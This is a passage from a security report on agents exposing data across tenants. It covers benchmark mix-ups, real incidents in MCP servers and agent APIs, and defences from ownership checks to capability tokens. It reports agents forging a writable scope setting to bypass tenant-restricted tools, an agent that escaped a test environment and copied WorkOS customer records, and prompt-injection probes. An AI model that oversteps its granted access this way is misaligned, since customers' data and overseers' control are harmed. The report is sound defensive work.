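Newer models did no better at this. Claude Opus 5.5 changed the wrong account in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 sol in 7 of 40. The name and zip code both matched, so the models had no sign that the order was a stranger's and no reason to refuse to cancel it. When the lookup returned both customers, neither model changed the wrong account.

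In the 13-model test, disclosures were still about three and a half times as common as changes. That fits the expectation that changes will make up a smaller share of agents' failures than of bug bounty reports, although one conversation could include both a disclosure and a change.

This failure begins with authentication. The shop accepted a name and zip code as proof of identity, but those details identified the wrong account. A later ownership check would approve the request, as it would if an agent had signed in with another user's stored login.

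Zhao and colleagues instructed the agent to act only on what the user's words authorized, but this helped little. Changes made without questioning the account fell from 211 to 189 out of 1,131 conversations. A stricter approach combined a warning in the lookup's result with a rule that a possibly ambiguous match did not prove identity. It stopped the two newer models from changing the wrong account, but when only one customer matched, their completed tasks fell from 67 of 80 to 2 of 80.

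Changing the lookup worked better, but showing the agent more records created a privacy problem. Agents that saw both customers often read both profiles to tell them apart, then repeated some of the wrong person's details. Partly hiding the addresses prevented most of this, but agents then asked customers to choose between the two streets, and named the other customer's street in nearly two-thirds of the conversations where this could be measured. The street check avoided both problems because it compared the address on the server without showing the agent any candidates.

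### How often would this happen outside a benchmark?

Zhao and colleagues created the matching customers deliberately, so the one-in-four figure is not an estimate for real shops. Suppose one in 1,000 customers shares a name and zip code with one other customer, and either is equally likely to come first. At the 12.9% average rate for the first-match lookup, agents would change the wrong account in about 1.3 of every 10,000 conversations.

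Lookups that silently return only the first match also seem to be rare. Among 418 lookup tools from benchmarks, MCP servers and other agent software, Zhao and colleagues found only four clear examples, three of them in benchmarks. A more common problem is cutting off a long list without indicating that more records exist, which about two in five of the MCP and toolkit tools that limited their results did. But nearly all of these tools returned at least ten records, so two customers with the same name would usually both appear.

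A separate experiment suggests that agents are less likely to act on an ambiguous request when a tool warns them of the ambiguity. Zhao and colleagues gave agents requests such as cancelling a named passenger's flight when two reservations matched. Agents built on 36 earlier models acted in 79% of runs when they saw one reservation and no sign of another. The rate fell to 54% when the tool also reported that there were two matches, and to 20% when it listed both. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra never acted in either of the last two cases, but they acted in at least 93% of runs when nothing revealed the second reservation.

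Existing customer service benchmarks can miss this problem even when their scoring rules cover it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes rules for τ-bench that penalize an agent for exposing another customer's personal data or opening an account with only a name. But no two customers in τ-bench's original retail data share a name and zip code, so the retail tasks can't produce the mix-up that Zhao and colleagues found.

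Two benchmarks for telephone agents handle identity differently. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a fictional bank's agent may look up an account to check a caller's answers, but its instructions forbid it to reveal anything until the answers match, so confidentiality depends on the model following them. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a utility company's verification tool checks the caller's details in code, and the account tools do not work until that check succeeds. They then use the verified account, regardless of any identifier the model supplies.

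The second design prevents an agent from mistakenly switching to another customer's account after verification, but it does not stop a caller who knows someone else's account number, name and postal code. The street check has the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues warn that a real service would still need proper authentication.

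## Which deployed agent products have exposed data across tenants?

Those tests used invented customers, but products with real customers have failed too. The best-known case is Asana's in 2025, and researchers and vendors described several more in 2026. As at McHire, the known faults were in ordinary code around the model, and no published account attributes a failure to a model choosing the wrong identifier.

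Agent products can expose data across tenants in three ways. The model can write another tenant's identifier into a tool call. A connector, the program that links an agent to a company's data, can mix up tenants and answer one tenant's legitimate request with another's data. Or an ordinary API that manages the product's accounts, chats or keys can lack an authorization check, which lets a caller reach another tenant's objects without involving the model.

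### Asana's MCP server

Asana released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 that let customers search and manage their projects in plain language through chatbots and other AI applications. On 4 June, the company discovered a bug that could show one organization's data to MCP users in another. The bug appears to date from the first release, according to the security company UpGuard (2025), in which case it lasted about five weeks.

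Asana told customers that it took the server down as soon as it found the bug. Lyons reports in The Register that the outage lasted from 5 to 17 June. On 16 June, 12 days after learning of the exposure, Asana notified every organization with at least one user of the server.

The bug affected about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Since the notices went to everyone who had used the server, this figure probably counts the customers whose data could have been exposed. It does not measure how many records crossed from one organization to another.

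Asana wrote that the exposure was "not a result of a hack or malicious activity on our systems", and UpGuard reports no sign that anyone viewed another organization's data. But Asana also asked customers to review the data they had recently obtained through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs, which implies that some of them might have received other organizations' data.

Lyons points out that Asana's incident report did not explain the coding error. Adversa AI, a security vendor, says the server kept copies of earlier results and gave one organization's copies to another without checking again who was asking. It also blames long-lived connections and a lack of testing with several organizations at once. Adversa AI presents this outsider's conjecture with more confidence than Asana's public statements justify.

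UpGuard says that the exposed data stayed within the MCP user's permissions, which fits the idea of a shared cache. Nobody has permissions in a stranger's account, so the limit makes most sense if it refers to the user whose data leaked. A cache of results that other users had properly requested would contain this kind of data. But a bug that ran one user's request under another user's login would expose the same data, so this detail doesn't show that a cache was the cause.

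The fault was in the connector. Asana's account does not establish whether ordinary requests could trigger it or whether an agent had to send another organization's identifier.

Similar flaws have appeared in software that agents depend on. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) describes a flaw in the official TypeScript toolkit for MCP that could send one client's responses to another. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) describes a caching bug that put other customers' data into 155 responses from a language model hosted by Cloudflare. The toolkit and the hosting service are components rather than agent products, but an agent built on them can inherit their flaws.

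### Missing checks in the APIs around agents

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent helps companies run their cloud systems and can have access to their servers, logs and source code. It streams its activity over a connection that requires a login token. Yanir Tsarimi of the security company Enclave, quoted by longform.social, found that the connection accepted tokens from any organization using Entra ID, Microsoft's login service. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29903 · Microsoft · Azure Sre Agent* (2026) explains that the system validated the token but did not check whether the caller was authorized for the target tenant. An outsider could therefore follow another company's conversations with the agent, along with the model's reasoning, its tool calls and credentials.

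DJI's vacuum server had much the same fault. Microsoft describes the Azure flaw as "improper authentication", although the missing step was authorization, so a count of authorization faults by label would miss it.

MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) dates the public record to 2 April 2026, about three weeks after the product's general release. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. STAR Labs' *Azure SRE Agent* (2026) lists Microsoft's exploitation status as "Not Exploited". Customers would not notice an eavesdropper, so the reliability of that status depends on Microsoft's connection logs.

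Paperclip, an open-source server for managing AI agents, can host several companies on one installation. GitLab's *GHSA-3xx2-mqjm-hg9x* (2026) describes a fault in the API for managing the keys that agents use to identify themselves to the server. The API checked that the caller had the right kind of login session, but not that the caller belonged to the company that owned the agent. A member of one company could therefore list, create or revoke keys for another company's agents.

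Creating a key did the most damage. The new key belonged to the victim's company, so Paperclip treated anyone who held it as one of that company's agents, and their requests passed its later checks. One missing check was therefore enough to bypass the ones that worked. Stored logins had the same effect in the experiment by So and colleagues.

GitLab's *GHSA-47wq-cj9q-wpmp* (2026), published the same day, covers the same three operations and adds that a new account belonging to no company could also use them. Both advisories list the same fixed version, so they almost certainly describe one flaw, which a count of advisories would include twice. One classifies the flaw only as MITRE's CWE-639, while the other also lists three broader weaknesses.

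An earlier Paperclip update had fixed the same kind of mistake in another part of the server. This supports OWASP's observation that developers can build a proper check and then forget to call it somewhere. Neither advisory mentions an attack. The potential harm depends on how many installations host unrelated companies, because a firm that runs Paperclip only for itself has fewer outsiders to keep apart.

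AutoGPT, a platform for building and running agents, did not check who owned a chat session. Walker (2026), in *CVE-2026-30950 Allows Chat Session Hijacking In AutoGPT*, reports that any logged-in user who knew the identifier of another user's session could take over that session. The attacker could read the whole conversation, and the original owner lost access to it. AutoGPT's developers fixed the fault in version 0.6.51.

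The attacker read the conversation only after taking over the session, so AutoGPT may have checked ownership when users opened a chat but not when they changed one. If so, this was the kind of action-level fault that the common two-account test misses.

Lovable, a service on which people build software by chatting with an AI, had changed its API to stop people from reading the chats attached to other users' public projects. In CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility*, the company says that it accidentally reopened those chats in February 2026 while reorganizing permissions. Researchers reported this through HackerOne, whose reviewers closed the reports because they mistook the missing check for an intended setting.

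Lovable first denied that it had suffered a data breach, then said it had made all the chats private again. The Stack (2026) quotes a researcher who found that a new project was protected but an older one still exposed its source code to an unrelated account 48 days after the first report. The researcher may have run this test before the final repair. The two sides were also partly discussing different data, since source code in a public project may be open by design, while Lovable accepts that the chats should have been private.

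In the Azure, AutoGPT and Lovable cases, the exposed objects were records of the agent's own work. These records can reveal more than a single protected object, such as an order, because they can contain parts of everything the agent read for its user, sometimes including passwords and keys. A company that checks who owns each order can therefore still expose orders through chat logs if it doesn't check who owns those logs.

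### Cases with an unclear cause

The report about Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, is much less certain. OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026) is a largely machine-written summary of a Reddit post from September. According to the post, simple configuration mistakes made it possible to find, reach and run code in other users' and tenants' sessions. OffSeq cites no statement from Atlassian and lists no confirmed fix.

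If the post is accurate, tenant isolation failed in the environment where Rovo runs its sessions. This is more like a connector mixing up tenants than a model choosing the wrong identifier, although the finder seems to have deliberately searched for the other sessions. It is unclear from the post whether the finder reached them by instructing the model or by connecting directly.

Check Point, a security company, found another link between users' ChatGPT sessions. The link ran through an internal Artifactory server, used to store software packages, which OpenAI has since shut down, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*. A shared service like this can connect two accounts even if the chat API correctly checks who owns each chat, so the flaw is a failure to isolate tenants but not clearly a missing object-level check.

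The clearest evidence of malicious use comes from the German web host Mittwald, whose MCP server let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, reports that an attacker found a flaw in the server, read the session tokens of customers who used it and compromised 56 customer projects. A session token identifies a logged-in user, so an ownership check based on a stolen token would have allowed the attacker's requests. It is unclear whether a missing tenant check exposed the tokens, so the breach does not yet count as an object-level authorization failure.

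| Where the fault lay | Product | What it exposed | Known misuse | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose the identifier | No confirmed case | – | – | – |
| The connector mixed up tenants | Asana MCP server | Projects, tasks and other data; about 1,000 customers affected | None known | Asana corrected the code |
| An ordinary API lacked a check | Azure SRE Agent | Other companies' chats, tool calls and credentials | None, according to Microsoft | Microsoft corrected its servers |
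| An ordinary API lacked a check | Paperclip | Control of other companies' agents | None known | Version 2026.416.0 |
| An ordinary API lacked a check | AutoGPT | Other users' chats | None known | Version 0.6.51 |
| An ordinary API lacked a check | Lovable | Chats on public projects | None known beyond researchers' tests | Lovable closed access to the chats |
| Unclear, but sessions were reportedly not isolated | Atlassian Rovo | Other users' and tenants' sessions | None known beyond the finder's test | Unconfirmed |

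### Incidents with other causes

CoreBreak, a flaw in several agent platforms, does not belong in the table. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, it let a logged-in user run an agent's tools directly, bypassing the model and the security controls tied to it (AWS, *CVE-2026-18830*, 2026). Amazon fixed this by rejecting the kind of input that made it possible.

The fault was in the validation of that input, not in an object ownership check. It could still have led to an object-level failure in a product that relied on the model to refuse requests for other customers' data. A proper ownership check inside the tool would have prevented that failure.

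Rein Security reported a five-stage chain of faults in a major retailer's AI shopping assistant. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) describes ways around the assistant's security controls. The researchers did not access another shopper's data, and the chain did not depend on a missing ownership check. The retailer had not fixed the faults by 16 July 2026.

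In October 2026, an AI agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment copied customer records in bulk from an internal tool at WorkOS, a company that sells login software. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* attributes the incident to public exposure, a weak credential, missing rate limits and late detection, rather than a missing ownership check.

### Crossings that nobody noticed

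None of the cases in the table is known to have been discovered because a customer saw another customer's data. Agents may rarely show such data, but users could also easily overlook it. Someone who asks for a summary may never see the records behind it. If another company's project adds one line to a long list, or one figure to a total, the result can look normal.

After the Asana incident, TechRadar advised customers to check AI-generated summaries for information from other organizations. A user could spot an unfamiliar company name this way, but not a total that wrongly included another organization's data. Users also couldn't find any data that the agent read but left out of its answer.

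The company running the agent may not notice either. Without an ownership check, a lookup of another tenant's record appears in the log as an ordinary successful lookup, and retrieving one or two such records does not cause the jump in traffic that can reveal a bulk download.

Such errors could easily stay hidden, as a calculation with invented inputs shows. At the earlier illustrative rate of 1.8 crossings per 100,000 calls, an agent that makes a million calls would produce 18. If users notice and report each crossing with an independent probability of 1 in 20, the chance that the company hears of none is 0.95^18, or about 40%. Even if the company received one report, it might mistake the crossing for an isolated wrong answer.

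Publishing habits also affect which faults become known. Customers install software such as Paperclip and AutoGPT themselves, so its makers have to announce a security fix if they want customers to install it promptly. A company that runs its own service can often repair a fault without customers doing anything, so it has less practical need to announce the fix. Microsoft published its Azure flaw anyway, but other companies may not.

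Advisories are also better suited to faults in code than to mistakes by a model. When an agent picks the wrong customer, its developers may treat the problem as a bad answer and rewrite the prompt, even if the fault is a tool that doesn't check ownership. The lack of confirmed cases in which a model chose the identifier is therefore weak evidence that this seldom happens. The common agent frameworks don't block such calls by default, so they don't explain the lack of cases either.

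Three of the five confirmed cases in the table crossed between organizations, compared with 8.3% of Kaur's sample. These cases can't test the prediction that failures between organizations will make up a larger share of agent failures than of bug bounty reports, because a search for exposures across tenants will find many that cross between organizations.

Exposure between tenants would be easier to detect if logs showed, for each completed call, which user was logged in and which tenant owned the object at that moment. Asana let customers request logs and metadata about their MCP users to look for exposure between accounts. A customer would struggle to identify such exposure alone, because only the service provider can see who owns the records on both sides. Even complete logs of tool calls would not show a disclosure that happens after an authorized lookup, such as when an agent posts the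 result in a shared channel.

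## How much do ownership checks prevent?

An ownership check blocks a request for another tenant's object whether the identifier came from a typo, a planted instruction or the model's mistake. Because the check is ordinary code that returns the same result each time, no model disclosed a stranger's order in the Verdict test once the tools included it. But some requests never reach the check, and ownership is sometimes the wrong rule for deciding who may see a record.

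### Four ways to protect order 1042

Suppose the owner of order 1041 is signed in and the agent asks for order 1042.

The tool's own code can check ownership. It fetches order 1042, reads the owner's customer number, compares it with the number in the login session and returns an error because the two differ. This check is easy to read and test, but the tool briefly holds another customer's order. If the tool also logs or caches each order as it arrives, the data can leak even though the tool refuses the request.

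A filtered database query avoids this by never retrieving the order. The faulty query uses only the order number:

```
SELECT * FROM orders
WHERE order_id = 1042
```

The safe query has one more condition:

```
SELECT * FROM orders
WHERE order_id = 1042
  AND customer_id = :session_customer
```

The server fills in the last value from the login session. No row matches both conditions, so the database returns nothing and the tool reports that it found no such order. The command that cancels an order needs the same condition, or the shop will have an action-level fault.

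With row-level security, the database adds the ownership condition to the query. An administrator attaches a rule to the orders table that limits each connection to the current customer's rows. The server sets the current customer after verifying the login. If a tool then runs the faulty query for order 1042, it gets no rows. For databases without this feature, *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) describes a substitute in which the application can read only a filtered view of each table, and querying the table directly causes an error.

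The fourth form restricts the calls the model can write. Baig and colleagues, whose system holds many hotels' data, removed the hotel number from their tools' parameters. The reservation tool accepts a status, a date and a limit, and the server works out the hotel from the caller's signed token, so the model cannot name another hotel in a call. In 12 of 56 trials, however, agents bypassed the tools by forging a scope setting they could write to. The setting that identifies the tenant must therefore be stored where the agent cannot change it.

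A tool that takes no tenant identifier may still take an object identifier. The shop's original lookup, for example, takes only an order number, and it is faulty until its query also filters by customer. A tool that lists "my recent orders" needs no identifier from the agent. To cancel one of those orders, the agent could choose from a numbered list that the server keeps for that customer, much as OWASP recommended for websites in 2007.

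### The check needs the right customer

An ownership check can approve the wrong request if it checks the wrong principal. For example, it might check whether the agent's service account has permission to open order 1042, or rely on a customer number that the model wrote.

The customer's identity should therefore reach the tool separately from the model's arguments. In one example from the documentation of Vercel, a web-hosting company, the server verifies the token and then passes the user's ID to the tool's code alongside the arguments. Code can still misread a genuine token. Baig and colleagues found that their own parser accepted digits from other writing systems, so group names that looked different to an administrator could refer to the same tenant.

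An ownership check needs the user's identity in the system's code, so it can work even if the model isn't given that identity. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) audited four related open-source systems for running agents and found that none gives the model a stable user ID or a list of the user's permissions. One of them, IronClaw, keeps a stable ID in its own code and uses it for ownership checks.

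Telling the model who is asking and what they may do helps, but not enough to replace an ownership check. *SudoBench* contains 135 pairs of requests that differ in one such fact. To pass a pair, a model must carry out the authorized request and refuse the other. Ten models passed an average of 5.8% of pairs without that information and 49% with it. Blocking every unauthorized call would raise the 49% only to 63%, because the models also failed to carry out 37% of the authorized requests, which an ownership check can't fix. The tests ran in April and May 2026, so newer models may do better.

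### What MCP and token exchange leave to the tool

Unlike the shop's service credential, a delegated credential identifies the customer to the order server, but with either one, some code still has to check ownership.

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) went live on 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). MCP's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. A server that supports it over the web must reject tokens that have expired or were issued for a different server. A program that communicates with the agent on the same machine instead takes its credentials from its environment, which may hold a single key shared by all its users.

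Tokens can also carry scopes, such as permission to read files. A scope like this covers a type of operation rather than a particular file, so it provides function-level authorization but does not protect individual records such as order 1042. Servers may require scopes that depend on a request's arguments, but the specification does not mandate this.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) comes closer to addressing the problem because it requires servers to ensure that they return no data to unauthorized parties. This requirement covers order 1042, but the document doesn't prescribe an ownership check, so each developer has to write one.

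The same document forbids an MCP server from forwarding the token it received to another API. The shop's MCP server therefore needs a separate token for the order server. A developer could satisfy this rule with the shop's service key, but the order server could then no longer identify the customer making the request.

Token exchange can keep that information. It is part of OAuth, a family of standards that lets people give an application limited access to their accounts. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a server can trade the token it received for a new one. The shop's MCP server would send the customer's token to an authorization server and receive a token meant for the order server, possibly with narrower rights.

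The new token can identify only the customer (impersonation), or it can identify the customer and show that the agent is acting for them (delegation). Either way, the order server can use the customer's identity to check ownership. With delegation, the shop's logs can also show whether the customer or the agent cancelled an order.

Jones and colleagues leave the contents of tokens and the rules of trust to each deployment, and an order server can accept a valid exchanged token without checking who owns the order. Systems may also differ in how they describe the agent. McGuinness (2026) observes in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegation across token types.

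The July release also requires models to pass more identifiers. MCP used to let a server store a customer's shopping cart in a session that the model never had to identify. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, proposed removing these sessions. A server now gives the model a handle, such as a cart number, and the model includes it in later calls. In Alexander's survey of 1,000 open-source servers, 90% did not use session IDs and only 2.5% stored application data under them, which suggests that the change is modest.

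Handles can turn up in chat logs and in other agents' prompts, so Alexander advises servers to check the handle and the caller together on every call. The Model Context Protocol can't enforce this advice because it treats a handle as ordinary text. Its *Security Best Practices* is stricter, forbidding servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. It also recommends storing each handle under a user ID taken from the verified token.

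### An experiment with three tenants

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured what such a check does for document search, where an agent describes what it wants and names no object. Search engines rank documents by relevance, so another tenant's document can come first simply because it matches best. Arceo and Narsing, who work at Red Hat, write secure retrieval as

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

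Here q is the query, D is the shared collection, θ is the relevance threshold, and P is the rule that determines whether user u may see document d. A document must be both relevant and permitted.

Arceo and Narsing created three tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents on partly overlapping topics. They tested the agent with and without a permission filter, and with its control loop on either the client (the user's side) or the server. In each configuration, users made 300 queries for another tenant's documents, such as a finance user looking for engineering material. Another 90 probes used prompt injection, for instance by claiming a different role.

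| Control loop | Permission filter | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | No | 98–100% | 80% |
| Server | No | 98–100% | 62% |
| Client | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Server | Yes | 0% | 0% |

A probe counted as a leak if the search returned at least one passage that the user had no right to see, whether or not the model repeated it. The rates therefore measure how often probes gained access to such passages, not how often the model disclosed them. The 98–100% figures also do not estimate how often ordinary searches leak, because every probe was a request for another tenant's material.

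The injection probes leaked less often than the plain ones. Without a filter, a plain query is enough to get another tenant's documents, and the added injection text may have made the queries match those documents less well.

Zero leaks in 300 probes would normally leave room for a true leak rate of up to about 1%. But the filter's design is stronger evidence than the count, because the filter is fixed code that ignores how the user words the request. The main risk is that a product will match a user to the wrong tenant or record the wrong owner for a document, since the filter will then check access against the wrong information. The experiment assumed neither would happen. Its mock login service always matched each user to the right tenant, and every document had a correct, permanent owner.

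The filter added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Contacting the login service took 14 of those, and applying the rule took less than one. A user would not notice the delay, because inference through a commercial API took 3 to 7 seconds.

### Filtering before or after the search

A filter can cause more trouble by missing results than by slowing the search. Some databases can't apply the filter during the search, so they fetch the best matches from all tenants and then discard those the user isn't allowed to see. In a large shared collection, the best matches may all belong to other tenants, leaving the user with no results.

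Arceo and Narsing tested this with a search that fetched five times as many passages as it needed. With 100 passages in the collection, the search found everything it should have. With 1,000 it found 10%, and with 50,000 it found 0.2%. Nothing leaked, but if the filter discards every match, an agent might tell a customer that an order doesn't exist.

Applying the filter during the search avoids the loss and can also improve the results, because other tenants' documents no longer take up places in them. In a test where tenants had very similar documents, filtering raised the share of relevant passages in the top five from 20% to 43%.

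### Why the server should make the check

In the experiment, no leaks occurred with the filter even when the control loop ran on the client, but this result depends on the client always using the filtered search. A user who modifies the client, or an attacker who takes it over, can call an unfiltered search, and Arceo and Narsing expect leakage to return to 100% in that case. In the shop, a check in the customer's phone app would have the same weakness.

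They recommend running the whole loop on the server, so that users control what they ask but not how the search runs. This added about 3 seconds to each request, far more than the filter did. For reads, a shop could get much of the same protection by offering no unfiltered route, since an order server that checks ownership on every request can safely serve an untrusted client.

### How developers find missing checks

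A tester with one account can't easily tell whether a returned order belongs to someone else. *AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026) presents a free tool that compares two or more accounts belonging to the tester. The tool lists the objects visible to each account, requests one account's objects while signed in as another, and reports a leak only if the response contains the requested object's identifier. Checking for the identifier avoids false alarms when a server returns an error page marked as a success.

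Barach built two versions of a small recruitment service modeled on McHire, one with an ownership check and one without. AuthProbe reported seven serious faults and one moderate one on the unprotected version, and none on the protected version. Six of the serious faults came from one missing check, which let each of the two accounts read the other's three applications. Because Barach wrote both services, this shows that the method works but not how many faults it would find in real products.

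AuthProbe tests only reads, so it misses action-level faults. It also treats whatever an account can list as that account's property, so if the list includes other accounts' orders, AuthProbe accepts them as legitimate. If a service has no list, AuthProbe has little to test unless the tester supplies examples.

Developers of an agent should make the same comparison on its tools as well as on the API beneath them. Testing the order server with customers' own tokens can't catch a failure in a tool that uses the shop's service key. Testing the tool doesn't require a language model, because the tester can call the lookup directly in Alice's session with Bob's order number. AuthProbe scanned 50 objects per account in about a tenth of a second on a local machine, which is fast enough to repeat after every code change.

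Monitoring can catch some of what tests miss. *A Non-Intrusive Traffic Analysis Framework for Authorization Risk Detection and Coordinated Response* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns from earlier traffic which objects each user has properly accessed. In a controlled test, it flagged 998 of 1,000 risky events and raised no false alarms among 1,000 normal requests. Real traffic is messier, and Lin and colleagues don't claim that the monitor would perform as well on it. An agent with a service credential would be hard to monitor this way, because all its customers' requests appear to come from one caller unless the tool passes on their identities.

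### Staff who may open every tenant's records

A support employee may need to open any customer's order. If the employee asks about order 1041 and the agent opens 1042, an ownership check that allows for staff access will approve the request, because the employee may open both. Baig and colleagues express the exposure as

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for every tenant t in E(p),

where E(p) is the set of tenants that person p may access. In words, one misled agent can reach everything its user can, and not only the records of the customer whose problem the user is working on.

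One test of ownership checks used a tool that took a tenant number and a server that correctly validated it. In 26 of 41 trials with a plausible pretext, the agent requested data outside the tenant it was supposed to be working on. The server returned the data all 26 times, as intended, because the caller had a right to those tenants.

One option is to let the employee choose the customer, for example by opening a support ticket, and have the server restrict the session to that customer. Every query can then use the same condition as before, with the ticket's customer in place of the signed-in customer. Baig and colleagues suggest letting the agent choose from a list of permitted tenants, but this is weaker because a misled agent can choose the wrong tenant. A shop could also issue a token for a single order or limit staff access to the current job.

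Ownership checks can also slow queries for users with broad access. In the hotel database, one way of filtering by a set of tenants made queries 57 times slower because the database could no longer use its index. Rewriting the query restored the speed where the tenant column had an index. A developer who tries the slow version first may be tempted to drop the filter for staff, who have the broadest access.

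### Access that should have ended

An ownership check relies on records of who may see what, and those records can be out of date. It also applies only when an agent makes a request. If a customer lets a friend track order 1042 and later withdraws permission, the friend's agent may still have the order details in memory and could repeat them without making another request.

Tokens create a similar delay. When a token lists its holder's tenants, as in Baig and colleagues' design, someone removed from a tenant may keep access until the token expires. Token exchange can prolong the delay. Jones and colleagues point out that an exchange doesn't tightly link the new token to the old one, so cancelling the customer's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the one the order server accepts.

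Short token lifetimes limit the damage. The exchanged token in the standard's example lasts one minute, and the MCP specification also recommends short-lived tokens. Developers who want stricter checks can look up current permissions on every call, which adds a delay similar to the 14 milliseconds that Arceo and Narsing measured for contacting the login service.

Alexander sees an advantage in keeping handles in the chat history, because a user can reopen an old conversation and continue. But that conversation may also contain handles to things the user may no longer open. A server that rechecks the caller on every request will refuse those handles, but it can't remove order details that the agent has already saved. The product has to either store only a reference to the order and fetch the details again when needed, or delete the saved copy when the user's access ends.

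### Answers in a shared channel

An agent can make an authorized lookup and still disclose the data to unauthorized people by posting the result where they can read it. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells a scenario from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. A chief financial officer connects an agent to a Slack channel. When a junior analyst asks about the compensation budget, the agent looks it up with the officer's credentials, and everyone in the channel learns the chief executive's salary.

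The scenario combines two faults. First, the agent used the wrong principal's rights, answering the analyst's question with the officer's access. Second, it answered in a channel the analyst could read. Checking the analyst's rights would have prevented this disclosure. But if the officer had asked the same question in the same channel, the check would correctly have approved the lookup and the analyst would still have seen the answer.

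Kolhe, who works on agent security at Okta, proposes that the agent retrieve only what every member of the channel may see. If A(v) is the set of records that member v may open, the agent may use only

⋂ A(v), for every member v of the channel.

Applying this rule before retrieval keeps the salary out of the model's input, whereas a filter on the finished answer has to recognize the salary however the model wrote it.

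The rule can make an agent useless in a large channel, since a single guest with no access rights limits its answers to public information. The agent could instead send the answer privately to the person who asked. The rule also covers only the people present when the agent looks something up, so someone who joins the channel next month may be able to read today's answers.

Kolhe connects the problem to four serious vulnerabilities from 2025, but they are weak evidence for it because none involved an agent answering in a channel whose members had different rights. In three, attackers used planted instructions to get data sent to an address of theirs, and in the fourth an attacker impersonated a user. The scenario is still plausible, because any agent that reads with one person's rights and writes to a group can cause it.

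### One forgotten tool

A shop's developers may add an ownership check to the order lookup tool but forget the tool that prints invoices. Baig and colleagues point out that with n tools and m tables of tenants' data, developers may have to remember the ownership filter in up to n × m places. Forgetting one produces no error. With 30 tools and 5 tables, there could be 150 such places. If each had an independent 1% chance of missing the filter, the chance of at least one gap would be 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%.

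A single tool without an ownership check can undo much of the benefit of checks on the others, because an attacker who can steer the agent would send every request through the unchecked tool.

Baran (2025), in *MCP security & AI agent authorization*, recommends checking permissions with one central policy service at every step. Baran's company, Cerbos, sells such a service. A central service keeps the rules consistent and easy to change, but a developer can still forget to call it, as OWASP warned about authorization systems in general.

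Row-level security addresses forgotten checks more directly, because a new tool gets the filter without its developer doing anything. Where a company can't change its database, Baig and colleagues send every query through one module that always adds the tenant condition and rejects queries written any other way. With row-level security, a query that bypasses the filtered views produces an error, while a query that bypasses the module can return every tenant's data. The live system Baig and colleagues measured used the module, which is the weaker design.

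Neither design covers data outside the database. An agent may also read from a search index, a file store or a cache of earlier results, and each of these needs its own filter. Comparing what two accounts can retrieve through each tool would help find the sources that lack a filter.

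## What do capability tokens add?

A capability token is an unforgeable credential that names a resource and grants specified actions on it. An agent needs a token for a particular order before it can make a valid request, whereas with an ownership check it can name any order, and code then checks whether to return it.

### Hardy's argument

The compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing file got the file's name from the user and the permission to write from the operating system. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy saw this separation as the design fault, because nothing showed that the permission wasn't meant for that file.

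Hardy considered simpler repairs. The compiler could have rejected file names in the system directory, but some users had a legitimate right to write there. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose whose authority it was using. That would have protected the billing file, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protection. At one point, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

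In Hardy's solution, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, which both identifies the file and authorizes the compiler to write to it. The compiler has a separate capability for its statistics file. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't pass one to the compiler, and so can't make the compiler write to that file by typing its name.

In the shop, the order number corresponds to the file name, and the service key corresponds to the compiler's permission. If the order server accepted only capabilities, the text "1042" would not give access to any order, whether the model had invented the number, copied it from a ticket or found it in planted text. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities are fundamentally different from access control systems, so they are more than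 a new way to store a list of permissions.

A deputy that holds several capabilities still has to pick the right one. Hardy's compiler would always do so, because a programmer wrote that choice into its code. An agent whose context contains tokens for both Alice's and Bob's orders might pick the wrong one, and the server would accept it.

### Why a secret order number is not enough

A long random order number can look like a capability because nobody can guess it. If the server returns the order to anyone who supplies the number, the number works as a key. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) calls such secrets pure bearer tokens, because whoever holds one has unconditional authority. It counts the "unlisted URLs" that people use to share private files among them.

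Anyone who copies such a number from a log or an email can perform every action the server offers on that object for as long as it exists.

An issuer creates a capability token deliberately and can limit what it permits. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, recommends that an agent's capability specify the resource, the operation, limits on values, an expiry time, whether the holder may pass it on, and any approval it requires. Unless the issuer also ties the token to a particular holder, a thief can still use a copy, but only within the token's limits.

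### Macaroons and order 1042

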